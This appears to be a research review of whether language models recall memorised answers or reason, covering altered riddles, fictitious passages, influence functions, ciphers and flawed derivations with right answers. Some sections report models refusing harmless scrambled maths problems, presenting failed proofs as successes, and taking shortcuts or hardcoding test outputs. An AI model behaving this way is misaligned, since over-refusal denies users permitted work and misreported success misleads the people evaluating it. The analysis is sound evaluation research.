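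GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. In one typical reply, each ant has two choices, which makes eight equally likely patterns. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, which is two of the eight patterns, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. Each step is correct for the original puzzle, so a reader who remembers that puzzle might approve the solution.

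Another reply began by stating the assumption that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". This reading is defensible, because picking randomly makes little sense when there is only one option. Stating the assumption also gave the reader a chance to reject it. The first reply made the same substitution without mentioning it.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Poor questions may account for some of the lost points. In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. Models chose the lions, claiming the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt him, as if they had starved for years. That answer is bad, but the paper's preferred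 answer, the room with the fires, is also debatable. The abstract says that models do worse than people on the variants, but the paper gives no human score that would show how confusing the variants are.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the question has a plain answer. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

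| Solver | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People found the altered questions much easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why the models did worse on them. The models looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to these questions. The scoring was also fairly generous, since it accepted unusual answers that made logical sense, such as one about a horse called Sunday that left town on a Monday.

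Expecting a trick can be reasonable, since a question that describes something odd and ends with "How is this possible?" usually has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models may have sensibly inferred this from their training data, but argue that they still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. People looked for an unneeded trick much less often than the models did, in 11.6% of their answers to the altered questions.

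The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart might also say "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing the change. The experiment shows that people who don't know the riddles handle the altered questions well, but not how people who do know them would perform.

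The prompt also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none of the models used an extended-reasoning mode. The results therefore cover quick answers with brief justifications. The models might have caught some of their errors with a long chain of thought.

### Completing a half-shown question

A drop in score is indirect evidence about what a model has stored. A more direct test is to give the model the beginning of a question and have it supply the rest word for word. Even a model that can solve a new riddle can't work out exactly how its author worded the second half.

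Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and measured how closely its continuation matched the real text. They chose 40% after a pilot in which the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while 60% left little more than a stock ending that a model could guess. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth".

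When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Differences in the models' general ability or the riddles' difficulty would not easily explain why the odds moved in opposite directions. The finding is still a correlation, and the most widely copied riddles may also have the most recognisable form, which could explain the result instead.

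Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but did far better on the altered questions. A model can therefore remember a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly.

In the completion test, an exact continuation of a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model has seen it, but a failed continuation is weaker evidence that it has not. Qwen3.5, for example, reproduced only one riddle almost exactly but closely paraphrased many others. Researchers also often publish their altered problems, so later models may train on those too.

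Fascendini and colleagues adapted this test from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), in which Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that contamination made some reinforcement learning results for Qwen models unreliable. If a model has already stored the answers to a test, training with an outcome reward may raise its score simply by making it recall them more often. The same increase on problems written after the model's training data was collected would be much better evidence of improved reasoning.

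### The strongest models and scrambled text

Recent models cope much better with some changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues applied 13 changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 while keeping the mathematics and answers the same. One change inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell each word backwards, mix the letters of two problems together or arrange the text in a grid. The prompt explains how to recover the original text for every change except "not not", which needs no decoding.

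On average, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Smaller open-weight models lost far more, including Nemotron-7B (53%) and Qwen3-30B (47%). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, so a large drop can be unrelated to reasoning or memory. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the model's safety filters misidentified the scrambled text as an attack.

Many of the other failures probably began with misreading the question. Scrambled letters are hard to read for models that process text as tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on AIME 2024 problems written back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. All the models did relatively well when the changes left most words intact, as "not not" does. This suggests that the smaller models' large losses came more from trouble decoding the text than from a weak grasp of the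 mathematics.

High scores on this test don't rule out memorisation either. Decoding the text gives a model the original AIME problem, which may have been in its training data along with the answer. GPT-5.4's result shows that the model doesn't depend on the exact form of the text. To find out whether it depends on a stored solution, researchers would need to change the problem so that the stored solution fails, as Huang and colleagues did with earlier models.

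More capable models can still fail when a familiar problem is changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the nine models on the original riddles and the largest drop when the trick was removed. GPT-5.4 lost about 43 points on the altered riddles, where it answered without extended reasoning, but only 3% on the scrambled mathematics, where it used its highest reasoning setting. The tasks are too different to attribute the smaller loss to the extra reasoning. A fairer test would run the altered riddles with and without extended reasoning. It should also include newer models, since the newest tested here date from early 2026.

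## When familiarity helps, is the model recalling answers or using learned methods?

If a model reads that Allied forces liberated France in 1944 and that Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958, and answers that 14 years passed between the two events, it may have memorised the answer from its training data. It may instead have learned from other examples to subtract the earlier date from the later one. Or it may have worked from the passage and been less likely to slip because it already knew the names. Any of these could explain why a model does better on familiar material, but a learned method would still work on new questions, where a memorised answer would be useless. If familiar names only make slips less likely, the model should still answer most new questions correctly, though somewhat fewer than familiar ones.

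### Real and invented countries

In the *MemoReason* benchmark (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues compared real passages with fictitious versions of them. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then made ten fictitious versions of each passage by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. In one version, apparently adapted from the article on France, the liberation of Velanthor takes place in 1938 and Tarvien Molquesp forms the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949, so the answer to the question about the gap between the two events becomes 11 years.

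Rules kept the new passages coherent, so that parts still added up to totals and events stayed in order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. Each fictitious question needs the same steps as its real counterpart. In some earlier tests, by contrast, the real and invented material had separate sets of questions, so one set may have been harder.

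The table covers the questions whose answers changed. "Inference" questions need reasoning that is not mainly about numbers or time, and "extraction" questions ask for something the passage states outright.

| Type of question | Drop across nine models (points) | Models with a statistically significant drop | Drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 to 7.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
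| Time | 2.6 to 15.6 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Inference | 7.4 to 15.7 | 8 | 9.6 |
| All three reasoning types | 6.5 to 8.1 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Extraction | 1.9 to 9.3 | 6 | 3.1 |

Familiar content therefore helped every model. It probably helped partly by making the passage easier to read, rather than easier to reason about, since most models also got worse at extraction without it. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on extraction, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning.

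Some of the drop may also come from oddities in the invented text. The invented passage calls the Stability Council "a semi-presidential system", which makes sense for a republic but not for a council. If repeated exposure to particular names were responsible, passages with more common names should show larger drops. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data they could search, and found no clear relationship.

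### Wrong answers that are not copies

A model that recites stored answers should sometimes answer "14 years" when asked about Velanthor. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer to a fictitious question matched the answer to the corresponding real question. For reasoning questions, they report rates of 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model.

These rates are averages over questions, and a question the model never failed counts as zero, so the share of wrong answers that were copies could be higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rate of 2.0%, gave 325 wrong answers to the 3,000 fictitious reasoning questions with changed answers. Each question has only ten versions, so at most about 60 of those wrong answers could be copies. That is just under a fifth, so most of the failures need another explanation.

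The invented names might also have removed the cue that triggers recall. To test this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The rates for the four models tested stayed low, between 2.0% and 3.2%.

This is good evidence against the idea that models usually skip the passage and recite an answer. It doesn't rule out all recall, because a stored answer could raise the score on real passages without causing mistakes on invented ones. For example, a model might fail to follow the dates in the passage about France but still recall that the answer is 14. With Velanthor it would have no stored answer to recall and might answer 9.

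OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which does not write a chain of thought, answered 9 to the Velanthor question. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version trained to write one, found the two dates, subtracted them and answered 11. Across all reasoning questions, the Think version scored 15.0 points higher on real passages and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones. Writing out steps helped with unfamiliar material, but it helped slightly more with familiar material, and the gap remained. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Its gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high, although the change was not statistically significant.

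### Tracing a method to its sources

If models mostly use learned methods, the training documents that matter for a reasoning question should demonstrate the method rather than contain the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the effect instead:

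influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L describes how the model's error on the document changes with each weight. Multiplying by −H⁻¹, which accounts for the curvature of the training error, estimates how extra training on that document would move the weights. Multiplying by ∇f then estimates how that movement would change the probability of the model's answer.

They ranked 5 million pieces of training text in this way for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential texts 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it appeared only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found texts outside the top 500 that contained results of the intermediate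 steps.

Questions about the slope of a line gave the clearest result. Texts that influenced the answer for one pair of points also tended to influence the answers for other pairs. Many of these texts showed the method, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), as a formula or as computer code. With the larger model, at least one such text ranked among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions.

The main weakness is that the 5 million texts are only a sample of the training data, so the rest could include more influential texts containing the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the answers that did appear in the sample had so little influence. The method also relies on approximations and doesn't account for later fine-tuning, and the questions were simple, and the models usually got them right.

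A later paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), describes a more direct approach in which researchers chose the training data. They pretrained models on sequences generated by explicit algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular algorithmic skills. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures from examples, although such sequences are very different from ordinary web pages.

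### A cipher that models know by heart

A learned method can itself be partly memorised. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. It is also the hardest to work out, because decoding a shift of n takes n steps backward or 26 − n steps forward, and the shorter of these routes is longest at 13.

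GPT-4 decoded almost nothing at most shifts of a shift cipher when it answered directly, but its accuracy averaged 32% when it wrote out each letter. Accuracy generally fell as the number of places to count grew, as expected if the model were applying the method with occasional errors. But it rose sharply at a shift of 13, which suggests memorisation. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

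The probability of the answer mattered too. The table shows results for 100 common words, such as "mariner", and 100 nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw".

| Material and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, 4 | 19 | 34 | 7 | 40 |
| Common words, 13 | 15 | 55 | 1 | 29 |
| Nonsense, 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 78 |
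| Nonsense, 13 | 7 | 19 | 9 | 65 |

On common words, GPT-4's written steps were right less often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4 (16 times against 26), but its answers were right more often (70 against 53). The steps therefore can't have been the only source of those answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with a shift of 13 the model could also go straight from the coded text to the original. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the decoded form of a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw", so it probably decoded those strings using memorised pairs of letters, which is closer to using a learned method than to recalling an answer.

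Common words also let the model guess. If the steps spell STAZ, the model may write STAY because that is a real word. This corrects the answer if the last step was wrong, but introduces an error if the steps were right.

Writing out the steps still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar overall trends. All three models predate the widespread use of reasoning models, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date.

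### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, asked whether memorisation gets in the way of learning a method. They used "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, his statement would make Ana a knight too, but she would have lied about him. So Ben is a knave and Ana is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ana is the knave. A program can make such changes and compute the new answer.

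Xie and colleagues scored memorisation as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but fails after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles it still solves after the change)

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles, often giving them only the answers. The models memorised heavily, with scores of around 50% on training puzzles with eight people. But they also got better at puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer people than in training. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. An eight-person puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain this.

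Memorisation and general skill can grow together. For example, a model might solve 20 of 100 training puzzles and fail 15 of those when they are altered, which gives a memorisation score of 0.15. After more training, it might solve 90 and fail 50 of those when they are altered, which raises the score to 0.50. It has memorised more puzzles, but the share of solved puzzles that it fails once they are altered has fallen from 75% to 56%. Llama 3 8B changed in this direction during training.

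The fine-tuned models' learning had limits. They got almost no puzzles right when knights were redefined as liars, perhaps because they associated knights with honesty. They were also small or inexpensive models trained on one kind of puzzle. Even in 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles without this fine-tuning, while the best of the other untuned models solved 11%.

### One direction for reasoning?

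Some researchers have looked for the difference between recall and reasoning inside the network. At each layer, a model represents its current state as a long list of numbers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and over questions that need a remembered fact, such as the capital of the United States. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

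r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

This direction separated the two groups in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A question's position along it also correlated with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed (0.84 in Llama 3 8B). Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the model's internal state as it answered. Pushing towards reasoning improved accuracy on reasoning questions, and pushing the other way improved it on memory questions. This suggests the direction affects the model's behaviour, but the researchers had to know the type of question before choosing which way to push.

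*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) re-examined the idea using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One direction sorted 400 questions into mathematics and factual recall with 99.75% accuracy. However, a simple classifier using only the words in each question reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect a question's subject rather than the process the model uses to answer it.

Nabi also compared the model with a version trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning. The two groups of questions were still easy to separate, but the direction had turned by about 63 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.453, where 1 would mean no change). This change matters for DiRL, a recent training method that computes the direction once and keeps it fixed during reinforcement learning. Nabi did not test whether DiRL works, and results from one small model can't establish how larger ones behave.

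Neither study can show whether a model recalled a particular answer, because both sort questions by type. A school mathematics problem counts as a reasoning question even if the model memorised its solution.

### Problems with no answer to store

If a model correctly solves a problem that nobody had solved, it can't have recalled the answer. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI presented a test made entirely of such problems, taken from questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe how Bloom chose 68 problems from a list of 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem and can spend at most $300 and 72 hours.

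GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems in the first evaluation, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, including solutions by people and other AI systems. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. If the published dates are right, no tested model could have learned a solution in pre-training.

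The conditions matter because "unsolved" can mean that the person keeping the list has missed a paper. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then in charge of science at OpenAI, credited GPT-5 with solving ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions already in the literature, which is useful but a form of retrieval. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten new results from Astra was stronger because it came with Lean proofs. Even so, a Lean proof doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the original problem, and none of the ten results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them.

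A new solution can still depend heavily on learned methods. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that used existing techniques from a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to it before. This is a far more demanding case of what Ruis and colleagues found with slope calculations, where models applied a documented method to new numbers.

In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI calls AI's research results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. An existence proof doesn't show how often a model reasons this way, or whether it does so when it has an easier option. A model can't recall the answer to an open problem as it can with a well-known riddle. The Lean checker also rejects failed proofs, while a chatbot's answer to a slightly altered riddle usually goes unchecked. So a model could prove a new theorem and still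 give the old answer to a changed riddle. MemoReason did not include GPT-6 Astra, so its results can't show how much Astra gains from familiar content.

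## How often is the right answer reached by invalid steps?

Lean checks every line of a proof, but researchers usually score language models on the final answer alone. Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with an outcome reward, then asked four PhD students to read 403 of its solutions to problems from four mathematics tests. All 403 had the right answer, but the students judged 152 of them, or 38%, to be false positives, meaning that they reached the answer by invalid steps.

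The rate depended heavily on the problems. Across this model and a second version with different training, the readers found flaws in 14% of the solutions that reached the right answer on MATH and 53% of those on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Extra attempts also made the final-answer score more misleading. With more attempts at each AIME problem, the model got more problems right at least once, but the number with at least one sound solution, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, levelled off at around 64 attempts.

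### Six kinds of false positive

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad steps led to right answers, and the readers checked and revised it. The final list has six entries.

| Kind | Cases | Example | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 | The question asks for numerator plus denominator, and both give 29 |
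| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for 1, 2 and 3, and declares it always even | It is always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 | The model writes the right value anyway |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | The question asks for the largest area, which an equilateral triangle has |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 | The question asks for the size of x without its sign |

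Some of these faults are much worse than others. A solver who divides by x and then finds that x is 2 can repair the argument with one line. An argument that n² + n is even can also be repaired with one line, because n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers must be even. Strict and lenient readers could therefore report very different rates from the same solutions.

Numerical coincidences are harder to repair. One question described a procedure that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. Any two rounds return a point to where it was, so undoing two rounds or six gives the same correct answer, (−7, −1), but the model showed no sign of using this fact.

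### The right answer on the third try

Another problem asks for every pair of functions f and g, from positive integers to positive integers, that satisfies a certain equation for all n. To get the left side, start from n and apply f repeatedly, g(n) + 1 times in all. Then start from n again, apply g repeatedly, f(n) times in all, and add the two results. The right side is f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1. In the problem's notation, f²(n) means f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. Qwen3-4B found it as follows:

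1. It tried f(n) = n and g(n) = n. At n = 1, the equation becomes 1 + 1 = 2 − 2 + 1, which is false.
2. It tried f(n) = n + 1 and g(n) = n. At n = 1, the equation becomes 3 + 1 = 3 − 2 + 1, which is also false.
3. It announced a different approach and substituted f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where this pair came from. At n = 1, the equation becomes 1 + 1 = 2 − 1 + 1, which is true, so the model declared the pair a solution.
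4. To show that no other pair works, it supposed that one existed, but then substituted the same f and g again. It also misread f²(n) as n squared. This gave n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for most n, and the model concluded that its pair was the only solution.

Mang and colleagues call the unexplained pair in step 3 a miracle step and the check at n = 1 an overgeneralisation. They class the misreading in step 4 as irrelevant to the outcome, but if the calculation in that step were correct, the model's answer would be wrong. The pair does work, because f(f(n)) + 1 and (n + 1) − 1 + 1 both equal n + 1 for every n. The hard part of the problem is ruling out all other pairs, which the model never did.

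The pair in step 3 may have been a lucky guess. The model was trying simple functions, and "always 1" is a natural one to try next. We can't tell from the text whether the model guessed the pair or recalled it.

### Asking for the answer alone

Mang and colleagues looked for evidence of recall with a test they call direct-answer probing. They made the model give a final answer with no steps and used beam search to collect its top 64 candidates. Beam search builds many answers in parallel, keeping only the most probable partial answers at each token. The researchers then checked whether the right answer was among the 64.

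The right answer was in the model's list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's solution had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives. So the model could often list the right answer even when its derivation had failed, but that answer could be far down the list, and the model would not necessarily have given it if asked for only one.

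One possible reason is that the problems were easy enough to solve without written steps. Mang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems at the first attempt even with steps. But that average includes problems it never solved, and false positives can occur only on problems it got right.

Lucky guessing is another possible explanation, though 64 different blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas or sets of number triples, which are even harder to guess, so Mang and colleagues would expect much lower figures there if guessing were responsible. They describe the figures as comparable across tests, although the range is wide, from 33% to 73%.

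A third possibility is that the model approximated the answer. One AIME problem asks how many numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The answer is 809, and the model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 809, 808, 506 and 1518. These are all close to simple fractions of 2024. For example, 1012 is a half, 675 is about a third, 506 is a quarter and 809 is about two fifths. The model may have been trying out fractions instead of recalling an answer. Mang and colleagues interpret such wide, problem-specific ranges differently, as a sign that the model drew on knowledge relevant to the problem.

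The remaining explanation is memorisation. A model that saw a problem and its answer in training may remember the answer but not how to derive it. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation probably contributed significantly, but acknowledge that the link is correlational and the other explanations may also play a part. The evidence is also thin. If the comparison uses only the 21 miracle-step solutions in the table, the difference between 83% and 63% is about four cases. Altering the problems so that the remembered answers became wrong would be a stronger test.

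Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help models find invalid steps, either. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the correct answers to problems and asked them to find errors in written solutions. Having the answers made no statistically significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the effect in the other was tiny.

### Thirty-two selected questions

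Mang and colleagues tested whether stronger models had the same weakness, using 32 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. Four leading models from 2025 answered each question once, and people checked the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed solutions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 | 14% |
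| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These aren't general rates, because the researchers chose questions that the small model had answered correctly with bad reasoning and left out every question it had solved properly. If such questions made up a tenth of a test and GPT-5 reasoned soundly on all the others, its overall rate would be about 1.4%. But the set also leaves out questions that the small model never got right, and stronger models might have even higher rates on those. The samples are also small, so four flawed solutions out of 29 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 32% on questions like these. o4-mini's rate may be too high because its solutions were very short, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

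One of the questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A sound solution can use the rule that x + y is at least 2√(xy) for positive numbers, and equal to it only when x = y. Applying the rule to each bracket gives

1 + 2a ≥ 2√(2a), 2 + 2b ≥ 4√b, 2a + b ≥ 2√(2ab)

Multiplying these shows that the left side of the original equation is always at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only when 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1.

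Claude found this pair by trial, tried a few others that failed and declared it the only one, without proving that no other pair works. GPT-5 simplified the equation but ignored the case in which a denominator is zero. Both solutions count as flawed in the table, although Claude's gap is larger.

### Experts mark full proofs

Many contest problems ask for a proof, so graders have to read the steps. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, a proof-based American competition. Their first evaluation began within hours of the problems' release. Four experts with olympiad experience marked each model's solutions out of a total of 42.

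Of the models available before the problems came out, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, with an average of 10.3 marks (25%). The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of the 11 models, with 12.6 (30%), but its developers released it after the problems were public, so its training data may have included them. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as successful solutions, except in two attempts where o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

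Petrov and colleagues also saw an effect of training models on final answers. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find and reward it. In one solution, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the problem's condition, but boxed only 2.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tested ten models on 200 proof problems, ranging from junior high school to undergraduate level. The best version of Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 59.5% of them, while four models proved fewer than 20%. That version did better on undergraduate problems (67%) than on junior high school ones (50%). An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the proofs, including its own. When it disagreed with human markers, it tended to be too strict, for example by rejecting the correct use of an unfamiliar theorem.

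A low score on proofs doesn't imply a high false positive rate, because a model that fails to prove a theorem may not have reached any right answer. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured false positives more directly. They took solutions with the right final answer to 112 contest problems and asked experts to grade the reasoning as a proof. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. False positives were therefore more than three times as common in o3 as in Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both were strong models from the same period.

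Expert marking has errors of its own. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives a p of about 5%, but the true error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges could also overlook the same subtle error and so agree.

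The evidence so far comes from finished solutions, but *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) examines raw chains of thought. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 that o3-mini wrote on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems designed to resist guessing. Thirteen ended in the right answer. In a substantial minority of these, the model skipped some of the intended reasoning, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing". In one case, it formed a correct conjecture and used it without trying to prove it. The mathematicians found no cheesing in more than half of the correct cases.

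About 75% of the 29 chains contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. However, a chain of thought is rough work, so it is unfair to judge it as a finished proof. A false formula that the model later drops does not harm the answer.

### Physics and chemistry

Right answers with false steps also occur outside mathematics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Any false claim counted as a false step, even a harmless one, but a plausible claim that lacked a justification did not.

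Even specialists found these solutions hard to judge. Physicists read 174 of them, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. He had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 false positives. In a close review of 99 questions, the researchers also found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer, so scoring by final answer can also penalise a sound solution.

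Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a broader problem they call solution hacking, where a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the question is meant to test. In chemistry, for example, a model may recall a compound and check that it fits the data without ruling out others. Across 11 models and three subjects, the share of right answers reached this way ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. The share for GPT-5.5 was 21.0%.

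A shortcut can be valid. One question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the check proves that the answer is right. Their rates therefore include valid shortcuts like this one as well as false positives.

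The rates also depend on a panel of AI models that looked for shortcuts. On a sample of 300 solutions that PhD-level experts also checked, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they judged clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. But the rates are lower bounds only if shortcuts are common enough. With the same error rates, the panel would flag 17 out of 100 solutions even if none contained a shortcut.

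The panel may be more accurate on ordinary material, since the expert sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy textbook problems, compared with 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The exact rates are uncertain, but a rise this large is good evidence that shortcuts become more common as problems get harder.

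Ren and colleagues then told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So when the models couldn't use a shortcut, they usually couldn't produce a rigorous derivation instead.

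Mang and colleagues tested only mathematics, but they expect similar problems in programming, where code can pass its tests because someone has written the expected outputs into it. The rates from mathematics and physics may not apply to fields such as medicine and law, where experts can disagree about whether a step is valid.

### How far the gap has closed

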